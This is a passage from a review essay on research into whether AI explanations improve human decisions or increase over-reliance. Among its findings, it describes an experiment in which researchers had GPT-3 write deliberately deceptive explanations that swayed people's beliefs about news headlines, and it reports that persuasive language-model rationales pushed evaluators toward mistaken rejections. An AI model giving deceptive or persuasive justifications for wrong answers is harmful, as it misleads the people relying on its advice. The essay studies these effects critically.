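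Four of the 11 participants noticed something wrong there. One who didn't said of the spike, "Not sure why, but the explanation clearly shows it... makes sense." On average, participants found 2.5 of the six problems and rated their confidence that they understood the charts at 5.6 out of 7. Some reasoned from the tool's reputation, including one who supposed that a publicly available tool must be doing something right. That remark is closer to the competence signal than anything in Hunsicker's questionnaires.

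Kaur and colleagues then surveyed 197 people with machine-learning experience. For about half, they rearranged the feature names on the charts so that the least important features appeared most important. This group rated the explanations about as reasonable as the others did, voiced suspicions no more often, and thought the model about as ready for use. Some made up stories to fit the charts. One explained how a college education, a full-time private-sector job and a civilian spouse pointed to high income, and concluded that it made "actual sense".

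The rearranged charts did affect one measure, though. People who saw them were less confident that the underlying model was reasonable, and the difference was highly significant, so they weren't responding only to the presence of a chart. They seem to have sensed a problem without mentioning it or acting on it. The more experienced participants were also less inclined to approve a model.

Everyone in both parts of the study used a tool. Kaur and colleagues can therefore show that explanations don't make professionals look critically at a model, but not that the same people would have been more careful without explanations. Two of the 11 participants instead gave up on the charts because they didn't find them explanatory enough.

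### Reasons written by language models

When an explanation consists of coloured words or a bar chart, the reader has to work out the argument. A language model writes the argument out in sentences, and it can do so for either side of a question. If explanations persuade people to accept wrong answers, those written by language models should be the most persuasive.

Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reported on a field experiment in which explanations led people to turn down promising inventions. Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) described the experiment in *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations*. They ran it with MIT Solve, which organises competitions for social projects. According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute, 72 experts and 156 community volunteers screened 48 submissions to a 2024 competition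 on global health, making 3,002 decisions in total. Some worked alone, some saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from OpenAI's GPT-4, and some saw the recommendation with a written rationale.

People with AI help were 19% more likely to decide as the AI recommended, especially when it recommended rejection. As Lane and colleagues describe it, this figure compares people with and without AI help, so it doesn't measure the effect of the rationales. They report that people given rationales complied more but made no better decisions. The 2026 version of the paper, which Wright quotes, reports that people who read rationales were particularly likely to go along with rejections, including mistaken ones, and so turned down more ideas that an independent expert panel thought should advance. They also made fewer "productive overrides", the paper's term for cases in which a person rightly ignores the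 AI.

To explain why this happens with rejections in particular, the authors argue that people let a persuasive text replace their own checking. There may also be a simpler reason. A rationale for rejecting an idea names a fault, and almost every early-stage idea has faults. A reader who looks for the fault GPT-4 mentioned will usually find it, much as the dermatologist finds an uneven border. A rationale for passing an idea gives the reader nothing so definite to look for.

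The interpretation has changed from one version of the paper to the next. An early version, *The Narrative AI Advantage* (Lane, 2025), interpreted some of the effects of the rationales as a sign of increased scrutiny, almost the opposite of the later conclusion. The 2025 conference version reports that both groups with AI help outperformed people who worked alone, and describes only "concerning evidence" that rationales may increase the rejection of unconventional ideas. In the 2026 version, bare recommendations improved decisions but recommendations with rationales did not. Bare recommendations also improved decisions according to an abstract that the seminar series TECHNIS published for a November 2026 talk by one of the authors. Both the 2025 conference version and the 2026 version found that people complied more when given rationales, but how the rationales affected their thinking is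 less settled.

In *Deceptive AI Systems That Give Explanations Are More Convincing Than Honest AI*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested the effect of deliberately false explanations. They had GPT-3, a long-outdated model much weaker than GPT-4, complete sentences such as "This is FALSE because..." for true headlines, and the reverse for false ones, and kept the most coherent results. About half of the 1,192 participants rated news headlines and the others rated trivia statements, on a scale from 1 (definitely false) to 5 (definitely true). After each rating, participants saw the AI's verdict, with or without a reason, and could revise their rating. About half of the verdicts were deceptive.

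A deceptive verdict without a reason raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points and lowered belief in true ones by 1.72. Adding a deceptive reason raised belief in false headlines by a further 0.32 points and lowered belief in true ones by a further 0.72. Both further changes were statistically significant, so reasons do persuade people of false things. But by these estimates, the verdict alone changed belief more than twice as much as adding the reason did.

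The claim in the paper's title is less secure. Danry and colleagues found that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, and suggested that novelty and emotion might be responsible, as they are for fake news. But the difference could arise simply because people who start out roughly right have more room to move when the AI misleads them. Someone who rates a true headline at 4 on a scale of 1 to 5 can move up by only one point but down by three. The researchers also didn't include this comparison in their registered plan.

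The researchers also mistakenly counted as true the trivia statement that the black box in a plane is black. Their "deceptive" explanation gives the correct fact, that black boxes are bright orange so that searchers can find them after a crash. The results above come from the news headlines, so this mistake doesn't affect them, but it raises the question of how carefully they checked the other items.

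People who did well on a test of careful thinking were no better protected against deceptive explanations than anyone else. Those who considered themselves knowledgeable about a false headline were, if anything, more inclined to believe it after such an explanation. Belief in false headlines was 0.35 points lower when the reason given did not logically support the verdict than when it did.

Other recent studies support this view to varying degrees. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), a large experiment that varied how persuasive the model's prose was, found that people relied more on the AI but were no more accurate. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) describes a study in *Nature Medicine* in which family doctors and laypeople judged images with an AI's help. In some situations, explanations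 did more harm than good.

SmarterArticles' *When AI Should Not Explain Itself* (2026) describes Cohen and colleagues' experiments with Claude's written explanations. People who read the explanations caught 16.2% of the AI's mistakes, while people who saw only the AI's estimate of how likely it was to be right caught 37.5%. The first version of the paper had "The Persuasion Paradox" in its title. In August 2026, Cohen and colleagues posted a revision that dropped the word "persuasion" from the title and reported that the differences in error-catching between the four kinds of support were not statistically significant (p = 0.055). The 21-point gap could therefore be due to chance, though it is large enough that a bigger study might well confirm it.

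### Could the users have checked?

Critics of the persuasion view object that many of these people had no practical way to check the advice. Someone who can't judge an answer on its merits may sensibly treat a good reason as a sign that the answer is right. In ordinary life it often is, because people usually find it easier to argue well for something true. Participants in these experiments couldn't know that the researchers had arranged for wrong answers to come with equally good reasons, so accepting those answers might have been a reasonable guess rather than gullibility.

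This objection applies strongly to the experiment with news headlines, because its participants could check a confident statement, such as one that Planned Parenthood was launching a bus tour, only against their own knowledge. The only kind of flaw they could detect from the text alone was a reason that didn't support its conclusion, and explanations with that flaw were somewhat less persuasive. The clinicians in Bussone and colleagues' study had no specialist training in balance disorders, so they were not much better able to check what they were told.

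Evaluators in the innovation experiment could only partly check the rationales they were given. They could compare a rationale with the submission, but they couldn't look up whether an early idea would succeed. A rejection counted as "wrong" if a panel of experts disagreed with it. Evaluators also had little time. In a working-paper version, Lane and Boussioux tie the increase in reliance to the high cognitive load of rapid screening, which leaves open whether people with much more time for each submission would have deferred in the same way.

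Kaur's survey has a similar weakness, because the 197 respondents couldn't explore the data for themselves. The 11 data scientists could explore the full data set in a working notebook and still missed most of the planted problems, but there was no comparison group, so it is impossible to tell whether the charts caused this.

The objection does not undermine the beer-review results. Everything participants needed was on the screen, and a review took about 17 seconds. People working alone got more than 80% right, so they could judge the reviews. Participants received 5 cents for every right answer and a bonus for scoring above 90%, which nobody could reach by copying a system that was right 84% of the time. They also learned after each review whether they had been right. Even so, the highlighted words made them worse at catching the system's mistakes. The logic questions are less clear because,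 although participants had all the material, checking an argument took nearly as much effort as solving the problem. Only 2% of the participants who mentioned using the explanations said they had used them to check the AI.

Hunsicker's result also holds up, and in one respect it is the better test, because the explanation gave people something specific to check. The chart marked an applicant's grade as a weakness, but the CV next to it showed that the grade was a strength, so missing information can't explain the effect. The effect is small, however, and came from an exploratory analysis.

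The apartment experiments also hold up, since every participant could see the number of bathrooms. They support a claim about attention more than one about persuasion. A warning or a first guess removed the difference, so participants could see that the price was wrong once they looked.

None of these three studies used prose written by a language model. The experiments that used such prose and found clear effects on wrong answers had people judge headlines and early-stage inventions, which are among the hardest things to check in this literature.

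## The view that explanations change little beyond the advice itself

People often change their minds when given advice without an explanation, as they did in Danry and colleagues' experiment on headlines and Cohen and colleagues' puzzle study. On one reading of such results, explanations make little difference to whether people defer to the advice.

Testing this view requires three groups: people working alone, people given advice, and people given the same advice with reasons. If the view is correct, advice alone should move people's answers towards the system's, and adding reasons should move them no further, whether the system is right or wrong. Without the advice-only group, researchers can't tell this view from the persuasion view, since both predict that explained advice will change people's answers.

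### An experiment with all three groups

*Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues, 2021) compared all three groups using real data. The researchers recruited 300 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. Half read short descriptions of criminal defendants and predicted whether each had reoffended within two years. The other half read census records and predicted whether each person had a high income. In each half, 50 people worked alone, 50 saw a system's prediction, and 50 saw the prediction with a rule listing the facts that were enough to determine it. Everyone judged 50 cases and learned after each one whether they had been right.

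On the income task, where the system was right about 84% of the time, people who saw its prediction did significantly better than people working alone. Adding the rule brought no significant further gain (p = 0.28). On the reoffending task, neither kind of help made a significant difference, probably because the system was only slightly more accurate than unaided people. It was right about 69% of the time and they were right 63.7% of the time, so copying every prediction would have raised their accuracy by only about five percentage points.

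People followed the system more often when it was right than when it was wrong, and seeing the rule didn't significantly change either rate or noticeably slow them down. People who saw the rule did clearly better on the income task than unaided people. Alufaisan and colleagues point out that without the group that saw only the prediction, they would have drawn "a reasonable but flawed inference" from this result that explanations improve decisions.

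The experiment was too small to rule out modest effects. With both tasks combined, it compared 100 people who saw the rule with 100 who saw only the prediction, which is usually enough to detect a difference of about four percentage points in accuracy but often too few to detect anything smaller. Seeing the rule may also have done some harm in the reoffending task. Of the 50 people who saw only the prediction, 10 scored higher than the system, compared with 3 of the 50 who also saw the rule. Chance could produce that gap, though it is in the direction the persuasion view predicts.

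### Pooling many experiments

Single experiments can miss small effects, so researchers combine their results in meta-analyses. Those described here mostly use Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the standard deviation, with a correction for small samples. By convention, a g of 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium.

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, pooled 370 effects from 106 experiments in 74 papers, published between January 2020 and June 2023. They included only experiments that reported how well people did alone, the system did alone, and the two did together. On average, people with a system did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than either people or the system alone, whichever was better (g = −0.23).

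Vaccaro and colleagues coded explanations only as present or absent. The gain over people alone was 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. Compared with the better of the person or the system alone, the combination scored −0.25 with explanations and −0.21 without. Neither difference was significant, and they suggested that researchers might put less effort into studying explanations. The relative ability of people and systems mattered much more. People gained 0.74 from working with a system that was better than they were and 0.40 from one that was worse, as one would expect if most of the gain came from the advice itself.

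The data do not fully support their suggestion. The analysis largely compares different experiments, and those with explanations may also have had different tasks, systems or participants. It also codes explanations only as present or absent, so a heatmap and a paragraph of argument count as the same thing.

Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, made a more direct comparison. (XAI is short for explainable AI.) Haag gathered 33 studies from 27 articles, all on classification tasks, and excluded studies that tested the same people under several conditions. People given advice with explanations scored 0.52 standard deviations higher than people given no advice, but only 0.09 higher than people given advice alone. The second difference, based on 7,706 people, was barely statistically significant. If scores vary as much as they did in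 Alufaisan's experiment, 0.09 standard deviations is about one more right answer in 100.

The real effect may be smaller still. It was 0.05 and not significant in the studies that Haag rated as having a low risk of bias, and 0.28 in those with a high risk. No type of explanation did significantly better than the others. An earlier meta-analysis by Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022), which covered only nine articles, also found no significant benefit over advice alone. A single experiment would need more than 1,900 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting an effect of 0.09, so Alufaisan's null result is no evidence against an effect of that size.

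The newest meta-analysis seems to contradict this view. In *AutoAnalysis*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) used AI agents to find and read studies of generative AI, and by October 2026 had collected 1,955 effects from 420 papers. They found that people gained more from these systems when the system gave an explanation (p = 0.002), which they had not found in 2024.

But this gain is measured against people working alone, so it could come from better advice in the studies that happened to include explanations. Vaccaro and colleagues also describe the analysis as exploratory and did not correct for the number of comparisons they made. For these reasons, the analysis doesn't overturn Haag's result. However, Haag covered explanations based on features, examples or hypothetical changes to a case, not free-form arguments written by language models, which may well have a larger effect.

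In *Is Trust Correlated with Explainability In AI?*, Atf and Lewis (2025) pooled 90 studies and found a moderate positive correlation between how explainable a system was and how much people trusted it. This is compatible with Haag's finding because trust is different from reliance.

### Explanations that people barely read

Explanations might add little because people don't read them. Laura Spillner and colleagues ran into this problem in *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* They had set out to compare ways of presenting explanations and had assumed that participants would read them all.

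The analysis covers 283 people recruited online, who each predicted whether 15 Portuguese university students would graduate or drop out. Participants made a first choice, saw the system's suggestion, and then chose again. The suggestion was right for 11 of the 15 students. Seventy-two participants saw only the suggestion. The others also saw which facts had influenced it most, shown as a bar chart, a text or highlights in the data table.

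Participants spent less than five seconds on the explanation in 44.8% of cases. In one explanation, the researchers also hid an instruction to choose the wrong answer, and 87% of the people tested did not follow it. That test was rather unfair because it used the easiest case of the set, and everyone had already chosen the answer the system then suggested, so they had little reason to read further. In general, people took about half as long over their second choice when the system agreed with their first.

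People did pay attention to the suggestion itself. Their accuracy rose from 65.5% to 72.3%, and when the system disagreed with them, they switched to its answer 42.9% of the time (48% when it was right and 34% when it was wrong).

The highlights had no significant effect on how often people switched, which is consistent with this view. But among people with no experience of AI, the odds of switching were about 6.5 times as high with the text as with no explanation, and 4.9 times as high with the bar chart. People also spent longest on these two formats. The estimates are very imprecise (for the text, anything from 2 to 22 times is plausible). For people who had experience of AI, the estimate for the text falls to about 1.8 times.

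Some of the difference between these groups may also come from a change of system. The group without explanations took part in the first round, but the researchers tested the text and the bar chart in a second round, with a different system limited to the same accuracy. At best, the results are a warning that the same study can include both explanations people don't read and explanations that persuade them.

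### Averages that hide opposite effects

Haag's meta-analysis measured accuracy, which can stay the same even when people's behaviour changes a good deal. Suppose an archivist sorts 50 photographs by whether they were taken before 1950, and a system gives the right answer for 30 of them.

| | Advice alone | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| Right suggestions accepted (of 30) | 21 | 24 |
| Wrong suggestions accepted (of 20) | 8 | 11 |
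| Photographs sorted correctly (of 50) | 21 + 12 = 33 | 24 + 9 = 33 |

Accuracy is 66% in both columns, but the over-reliance rate has risen from 40% to 55%. In general, for two-choice questions,

$$\text{change in accuracy} = p\,\Delta_R - (1-p)\,\Delta_W,$$

where $p$ is the share of advice that is right, $\Delta_R$ is the change in the rate of accepting right advice, and $\Delta_W$ is the change for wrong advice. For the archivist, this gives 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 15 = 0 points. Bansal and colleagues' beer reviews were a real case of such cancelling.

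The formula also makes a small positive average hard to interpret. If advice is right 75% of the time, accepting both right and wrong advice 10 percentage points more often would improve accuracy by 5 points. Haag's 0.09 could therefore mean that explanations do almost nothing, or that they make people slightly more likely to accept any advice, which helps because most of it is right. The second possibility is a mild form of the persuasion view.

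The used-car experiment by Mishra and colleagues leaves the same doubt. Explanations raised the share of cases in which people followed right advice or overrode wrong advice by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the system presented its advice. People overrode wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them. The difference was not significant, but the confidence interval allows a true rate with explanations of about 32% to 44%. The result is therefore compatible both with no effect on how often people override wrong advice and with a fall of about eight points.

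Measuring acceptance of right and wrong advice separately would still miss effects that cancel out between people. For example, two archivists might each accept 8 of the 20 wrong suggestions without explanations. With explanations, one might accept 11 and the other 5, leaving the average at 8.

Cau and Spano (2025) measured need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. When the system was wrong and unsure of its answer, explanations of individual predictions reduced over-reliance among people low in need for cognition and increased it among people high in it, the reverse of what one might expect.

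Effects may also run in opposite directions across studies. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human—AI synergy*, reanalysed the 74 papers from the 2024 meta-analysis to test whether learning the right answer after each case made a difference. When participants had explanations but no such feedback, people and system together did worse than the better of the two alone (g = −0.31). The estimate was +0.30 when they had both.

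The positive figure is based on only 24 effects, and its interval includes zero. None of the studies had varied feedback experimentally, so Berger and colleagues call their results correlational. Feedback alone isn't enough to make explanations help, since Alufaisan's participants received it after every case and the explanations still made no clear difference. Still, the near-zero difference that Vaccaro and colleagues reported in 2024 may be an average over studies in which explanations helped and studies in which they did harm.

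### Telling no effect from effects that cancel

To separate the two, a study would need an advice-only group, separate acceptance rates for right and wrong advice, and plenty of wrong advice. In Alufaisan's income task, each person saw only about eight wrong predictions, too few to measure one person's over-reliance precisely.

Finding opposite effects between people is harder. Researchers can decide beforehand which traits they expect to matter, such as experience with AI, and recruit enough people of each kind. Or they can observe the same people with and without explanations over many cases, but people may carry what they learned from the explanations into the cases without them, which is why Haag excluded such studies. The spread of the results is a clue that is easier to get. If explanations make some people more reliant and others less, over-reliance rates will usually vary more from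 person to person in the group with explanations, even when the two groups' averages are equal. Recording how long people look at the explanations would also help, because researchers can't measure the effect of reading explanations if nobody read them.

Even then, a non-significant difference is not evidence of no effect. To establish that explanations change little, researchers have to say in advance how large a change would matter, then show that the plausible range for the effect lies entirely below that size. Suppose a change of five percentage points in the over-reliance rate would matter, and people's rates have a standard deviation of 20 points. If explanations had no effect, a study would need about 275 people in each group for an 80% chance of ruling out a change that large. Alufaisan and colleagues had 50 in each group for each task.

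## The view that explanations help when they make answers easier to check

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2023) argue in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that people weigh the effort of checking advice against what they stand to gain, mostly without noticing. On this account, an explanation reduces over-reliance if it makes checking much easier, but does little if following the explanation takes as much work as solving the problem. This gives researchers who suspect that opposite effects are cancelling out some idea of where explanations should help.

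### When checking is worth the effort

Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this trade-off in words, but it is easy to write as a formula. A person checks the advice when

$$q \times d \times V > C,$$

where $q$ is how likely the person thinks it is that the advice is wrong, $d$ is the chance that a check would expose the mistake and lead to the right answer, $V$ is the value of avoiding the mistake, and $C$ is the cost of checking.

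Suppose a clerk at a letting agency asks a program whether a lease allows subletting. She thinks it gets one lease in five wrong, and she expects to catch nine mistakes in ten if she checks. Each mistake she misses leads to 20 minutes of phone calls. Checking therefore saves her an average of 0.2 × 0.9 × 20 = 3.6 minutes of phone calls per lease.

Reading the whole lease takes ten minutes. If the program gives a long argument that draws on clauses from throughout the lease, following it also takes about ten minutes, so she accepts the answer unchecked. If the program shows her the clause on subletting, she can check the answer in one minute, which makes checking worthwhile. Her over-reliance rate falls from 100% to 10%.

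The explanation would make no difference if the lease were short enough for her to read in a minute. It would also matter less if a mistake lost her two hours, because checking would then save 21.6 minutes, so she would work through even the long argument.

By the same formula, an explanation that makes checking quicker can also make it seem less necessary. If a polished explanation convinces the clerk that the program is wrong only once in 50 leases, she expects a check to save her just 0.36 minutes, so she skips it even when it takes only one minute.

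### Five studies with mazes

Vasconcelos and colleagues tested their account in five studies with 731 people recruited online. Participants chose a maze's true exit from four candidates, with a suggestion from a simulated AI system. The researchers made 80% of the suggestions correct, close to the 83.5% accuracy that people achieved alone in pilot tests. When a suggestion was wrong, the path shown to explain it went through a wall, so anyone who traced the path could see the mistake.

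The first study varied the difficulty of the task. Half of its 340 participants saw only the suggestion, and half also saw the path highlighted on the maze. On mazes of 10 by 10 squares, the path made no difference to over-reliance, as the researchers had predicted. On 50 by 50 mazes, it clearly reduced over-reliance. If the estimate is in log-odds, as it appears to be, the odds of accepting a wrong exit were nearly six times as high without the path, with a plausible range of about 2 to 16. The researchers had also predicted a reduction on 25 by 25 mazes, but they didn't find one.

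In the second study, another 170 people saw a harder-to-follow explanation, with the path written out beside the maze ("left, up, right, up..."). They over-relied more than people who saw the highlighted path, and about as much as people with no explanation. This counts against the view that the mere presence of an explanation makes people more compliant. But the researchers recruited the written-path group separately and compared it with people from the first study, instead of randomly assigning people to the groups, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

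In the third study, the researchers made wrong suggestions as obvious as they could. For 15 people, the highlighted path turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of them accepted a wrong exit, though each saw only about three wrong suggestions. The colour also showed them which suggestions were wrong, but a real program that could detect where its path crossed a wall would not recommend that path.

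In the fourth study, 114 participants earned one cent for each maze they got right in one half of the session and 50 cents in the other. They over-relied less when the pay was higher. On hard mazes, the highlighted path again reduced over-reliance, replicating the main finding with new participants.

In the last study, 76 people chose between earning 100 credits with the suggestion alone and earning fewer with an explanation as well. They gave up about 19 more credits for a highlighted path than for a written one, and about 17 more on medium mazes than on easy ones. People were apparently willing to pay for explanations that saved them work.

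These results are good evidence for the account, but only for mazes. A path through a maze shows conclusively whether the exit is right, and few explanations of real advice allow such a complete check. The task also had low stakes, and some participants found it fun. In pilot studies, even small changes to the screen, such as adding a progress bar or giving the AI a name, affected the results.

This view would explain why the explanations Bansal and colleagues tested didn't improve accuracy, since they saved people little effort in checking answers. But the effort of checking can't explain why highlighting did harm when the system was wrong about a beer review. Perhaps the highlighting made mistakes seem less likely.

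### Explanations that settle the question

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, make the stronger claim that explanations help people make decisions only to the extent that they let people verify the answer. They compare the maze task to a class of problems in computer science whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. One such problem is to colour the dots of a network with three colours so that no two connected dots share a colour. Finding a colouring may take an exhaustive search, but anyone can check a finished one by looking at each connection once.

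Explanations in the same format can differ in whether they make an answer easier to check. Suppose a program answers that Albert Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights the sentence in a trusted encyclopaedia that gives his birthplace. The reader can check the answer by reading that sentence. Another program labels a film review positive and highlights its praise for the special effects, but further down the reviewer calls the film terrible. To check that label, the reader still has to read the rest of the review.

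Even a path through a maze lets the reader check only some answers. If the question is which of three exits is nearest, a path to the recommended exit is little help, because the reader can't compare it with paths to the other two. Fok and Weld conjecture that showing the shortest paths to all three exits would help.

To support their claim, they sorted 29 tasks from earlier experiments. The explanations allowed verification in five, and in all five, people working with the system did better than either people or the system alone. In the other 24, the explanations did not allow verification, and there was no clear case in which they produced this result. (In three of the 24, the combination did do better than either alone, but it also did so without explanations.)

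This split may look so clean because Fok and Weld decided which explanations allowed verification after the results were known. They acknowledge that verifiability is a matter of degree. For example, they counted Bansal and colleagues' logic arguments as impossible to verify, though a patient reader could have worked through them. Their claim would be more convincing if someone sorted the explanations before seeing the results.

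If the claim is right, it matters little for a single decision whether an explanation is faithful to how the model reached its answer. Even an invented justification helps if the reader can use it to check the answer. An accurate list of a large model's numerical weights doesn't help, because the reader can't check the answer with it.

### The wolf in the snow

Fok and Weld limit their argument to individual decisions. They leave out uses such as finding faults in a model, where explanations had their best-known early success. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, a method for estimating which parts of an input drove a model's output. To test whether LIME could expose a bad model, Ribeiro and his colleagues deliberately trained one to tell wolves from huskies using 20 photographs. Every wolf had snow behind it and no husky did, so the model learned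 to call any animal on snow a wolf.

The researchers showed ten of the model's predictions, eight of them right, to 27 graduate students who had taken a course in machine learning. Ten students trusted the model to work well in the real world, and 12 mentioned snow as something it might be using. The students then saw the same photographs along with the parts of each that had most influenced the model. After that, only three trusted it, and 25 mentioned snow.

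No group looked at the photographs a second time without explanations, so some of the change may have come from a second chance to think. The students also saw only a bad model, so explanations that lowered trust in every model would have given the same result.

In a second experiment in the paper, which partly addresses this problem, crowd workers chose between two models that sorted texts about atheism from texts about Christianity. One model scored higher on the standard test (94.0% against 88.6%) but lower on new web pages (57.3% against 69.0%), because it had learned clues, such as authors' names, that did not help on the new pages. Workers who saw explanations were good at picking the model that did better on the new pages.

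In both experiments, people judged a model as a whole. They needed to spot the flaw only once, and they had several examples to find it in. The same explanations would be a poor guide to whether a single prediction is right. The wolf model relied on snow throughout and was still right about eight of the ten photographs, so a student who rejected every prediction based on the background would have rejected eight right answers. Fok and Weld call such answers right for the wrong reason.

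Anyone can recognise snow, which probably also helped. The data scientists in Kaur and colleagues' study had to look for faults in charts, and missed most of them.

### Making people think before they accept

An explanation that makes checking easy only helps people who look at it. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three forms of "cognitive forcing", which means making people think before they accept advice. Some participants had to answer before they saw the advice, some had to wait 30 seconds for it, and some saw it only if they clicked a button.

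The 199 participants looked at photographs of meals. For each meal, they picked out the ingredient highest in carbohydrates and chose a substitute with a similar flavour. A simulated AI system listed the ingredients it had recognised and suggested a swap, with figures for carbohydrates and flavour. In a quarter of the cases, it missed the main source of carbohydrates. People could catch this mistake by comparing the list with the photograph.

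When the system was wrong about which ingredient to replace, people who saw the advice and explanation straight away followed the advice 64% of the time and found the right ingredient 8% of the time. With cognitive forcing, they followed it 48% of the time and found the right ingredient 27% of the time. This is an improvement, but people with no AI help found the right ingredient 49% of the time on the same questions.

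Cognitive forcing did not improve accuracy overall. Participants found the right ingredient 57% of the time with it and 56% without it. Based on these figures, their accuracy when the system was right must have fallen from about 72% to 67%. The designs seem to have made people more sceptical of good advice as well as bad.

Participants also rated the forcing designs as more complex (2.95 against 2.64 on a five-point scale). People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others only on the harder measure, which required the best substitute as well as the right ingredient. Both groups gained on the measure that required only the right ingredient.

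The three designs did not differ significantly from one another, so the experiment gives no particular reason to prefer answering first. Every group with AI help also saw explanations, so Buçinca and colleagues can't tell whether cognitive forcing made people use the explanations or would have worked just as well without them.

### Explaining only when trust is low

Delays and extra steps are a nuisance when someone is already using advice sensibly. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to intervene only when people were likely to make mistakes. Participants answered 30 questions in a row. After each one they learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI system from 0 to 10. Laypeople answered school science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from lists of symptoms.

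Doctors accepted 26% of the system's wrong diagnoses when their trust was high and 8% when it was lower. They rejected 68% of the system's correct diagnoses when their trust was low and 40% otherwise.

The researchers therefore showed an explanation supporting the advice only when trust was 4 or below. Under-reliance at those moments fell by 13% to 31%, depending on the task and on how well the system's stated certainty matched its accuracy. Showing explanations every time worked less well, and made the doctors' final diagnoses less accurate than they were with no explanations. When trust was above 8, the researchers instead showed reasons why the advice might be wrong, and over-reliance fell by 10% to 23%.

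They then tried both measures with a real language model, the small Llama 3.1 8B from 2024. When trust was low, under-reliance fell from 65.1% to 44.4%, and when trust was high, over-reliance fell from 56.4% to 42.4%. Each group had only 30 people. The comparison is also imperfect, because what people had seen earlier in the session affected their trust, and therefore which answers counted as low-trust or high-trust.

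Checking probably doesn't explain all of Srinivasan and Thomason's results. An argument for the advice may persuade people to accept it, which is useful when they are rejecting too much good advice. When trust was high, making people wait ten seconds before deciding also reduced over-reliance, even though it gave them no new information to check.

The practical obstacle is that most software can't measure how much a user trusts it. The researchers tried five ways of estimating trust from how the session had gone, but none scored above 0.5, on a scale from 0 to 1, at identifying moments of high or low trust. People at work also seldom learn the right answer straight after each decision.

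### Sources and contradictions in chatbot answers

A link to a source can make a chatbot's answer easier to check, and providing one doesn't require measuring trust. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) gave 308 people eight factual questions each, with answers from a fictional chatbot that was wrong half the time. They chose questions that fewer than half of a pilot group got right. They wrote the chatbot's answers with 2024 versions of ChatGPT and Perplexity, and varied whether an answer came with an explanation, three links, both or neither.

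| Shown with the answer | Agreed with wrong answers | Agreed with right answers | Correct overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 78.2% | 67.2% | 44.5% |
| Explanation | 82.8% | 78.2% | 47.7% |
| Sources | 68.2% | 73.4% | 52.6% |
| Both | 76.9% | 79.9% | 51.5% |

Explanations made people agree more with the chatbot whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more when it was right and less when it was wrong, as the checking view predicts. But adding an explanation to the sources raised agreement with wrong answers almost to the level seen with neither. *Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review, distinguishes cues that make an answer easier to verify from cues that make it look more authoritative.

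Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked a link. When the chatbot was wrong, people who clicked were right 37.0% of the time, and people who had links but didn't click were right 24.2% of the time. Even those who clicked usually got the answer wrong, though the sources tended to be accurate and relevant. People also spent about twice as long on a question when they clicked (2.11 minutes against 1.08). Participants received a flat $3.75 however they answered, so they earned nothing extra for taking longer.

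Some explanations contradicted themselves, which was an easier clue to check. One included the claim that more than two-thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, but gave the populations as about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for South America. People agreed with wrong answers 69.7% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83.3% of the time when it didn't. Only three of the 12 wrong explanations contained contradictions, which had arisen by chance, so other differences between the questions could account for some of the gap. Software could point out contradictions, but Kim and colleagues tested only what people noticed for themselves.

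### Explanations that cite the evidence

An explanation can also point to evidence that the user already has. Gor, Sung and colleagues studied this in *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), using trivia tournaments with 23 experienced players and 16 AI systems. In one part of the game, each team agreed on an answer, saw suggestions and explanations from two systems, and then gave a final answer. The teams' first answers were right 42.8% of the time and their final answers 81.7%. Always picking the better of the two suggestions would have given 77.6%.

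Teams abandoned wrong answers 12% more often when an explanation cited specific clues from the question. Gor and colleagues also ranked features of explanations by how well they predicted whether an answer was right, and by how well they predicted whether players would choose it. Use of evidence from the question was the only feature in the top six of both rankings. Otherwise, players tended to rely on surface features such as quotations, although a coherent argument was a better sign that the answer was right.

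These findings are correlations, because the researchers did not vary the explanations themselves, and the systems that cited clues may also have been better at the game. Explanations also had little influence on teams' revisions, which teams attributed to the explanation only 4.4% of the time, compared with 54.8% for agreement between the AI systems. Quotations are also likely to attract people to wrong answers, since players favoured them whether or not the reasoning was sound.

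### Where checking stays expensive

The trivia players knew the subject well enough to recognise a good clue. Fok and Weld point out that every kind of verification needs some knowledge like this. A person checking a maze has to know what counts as a valid path. A patient shown a highlighted border on a mole can't tell whether it indicates cancer, however clear the highlighting is. For that patient, $d$ in the formula is close to zero, so checking isn't worth even a small effort.

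For other questions, nobody can check the answer at the time. Whether a defendant will reoffend depends on things that haven't happened yet, so a list of the facts behind a prediction can't show whether it is right. The price of a used car also depends partly on chance. In Mishra and colleagues' experiment with car prices, written explanations raised acceptance of right advice from 69.9% to 74.6% but did not help people reject wrong advice.

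When people can't check an answer, their best option may be to follow whichever is more likely to be right, their own judgement or the system's. Fok and Weld give the example of a person who is right 60% of the time and a system that is right 99.999% of the time. If the person follows the system when it makes one of its rare mistakes, this is over-reliance by the usual definition, even though the decision was sensible. Fok and Weld would rather judge reliance by what the person could expect beforehand than by how the case turned out.

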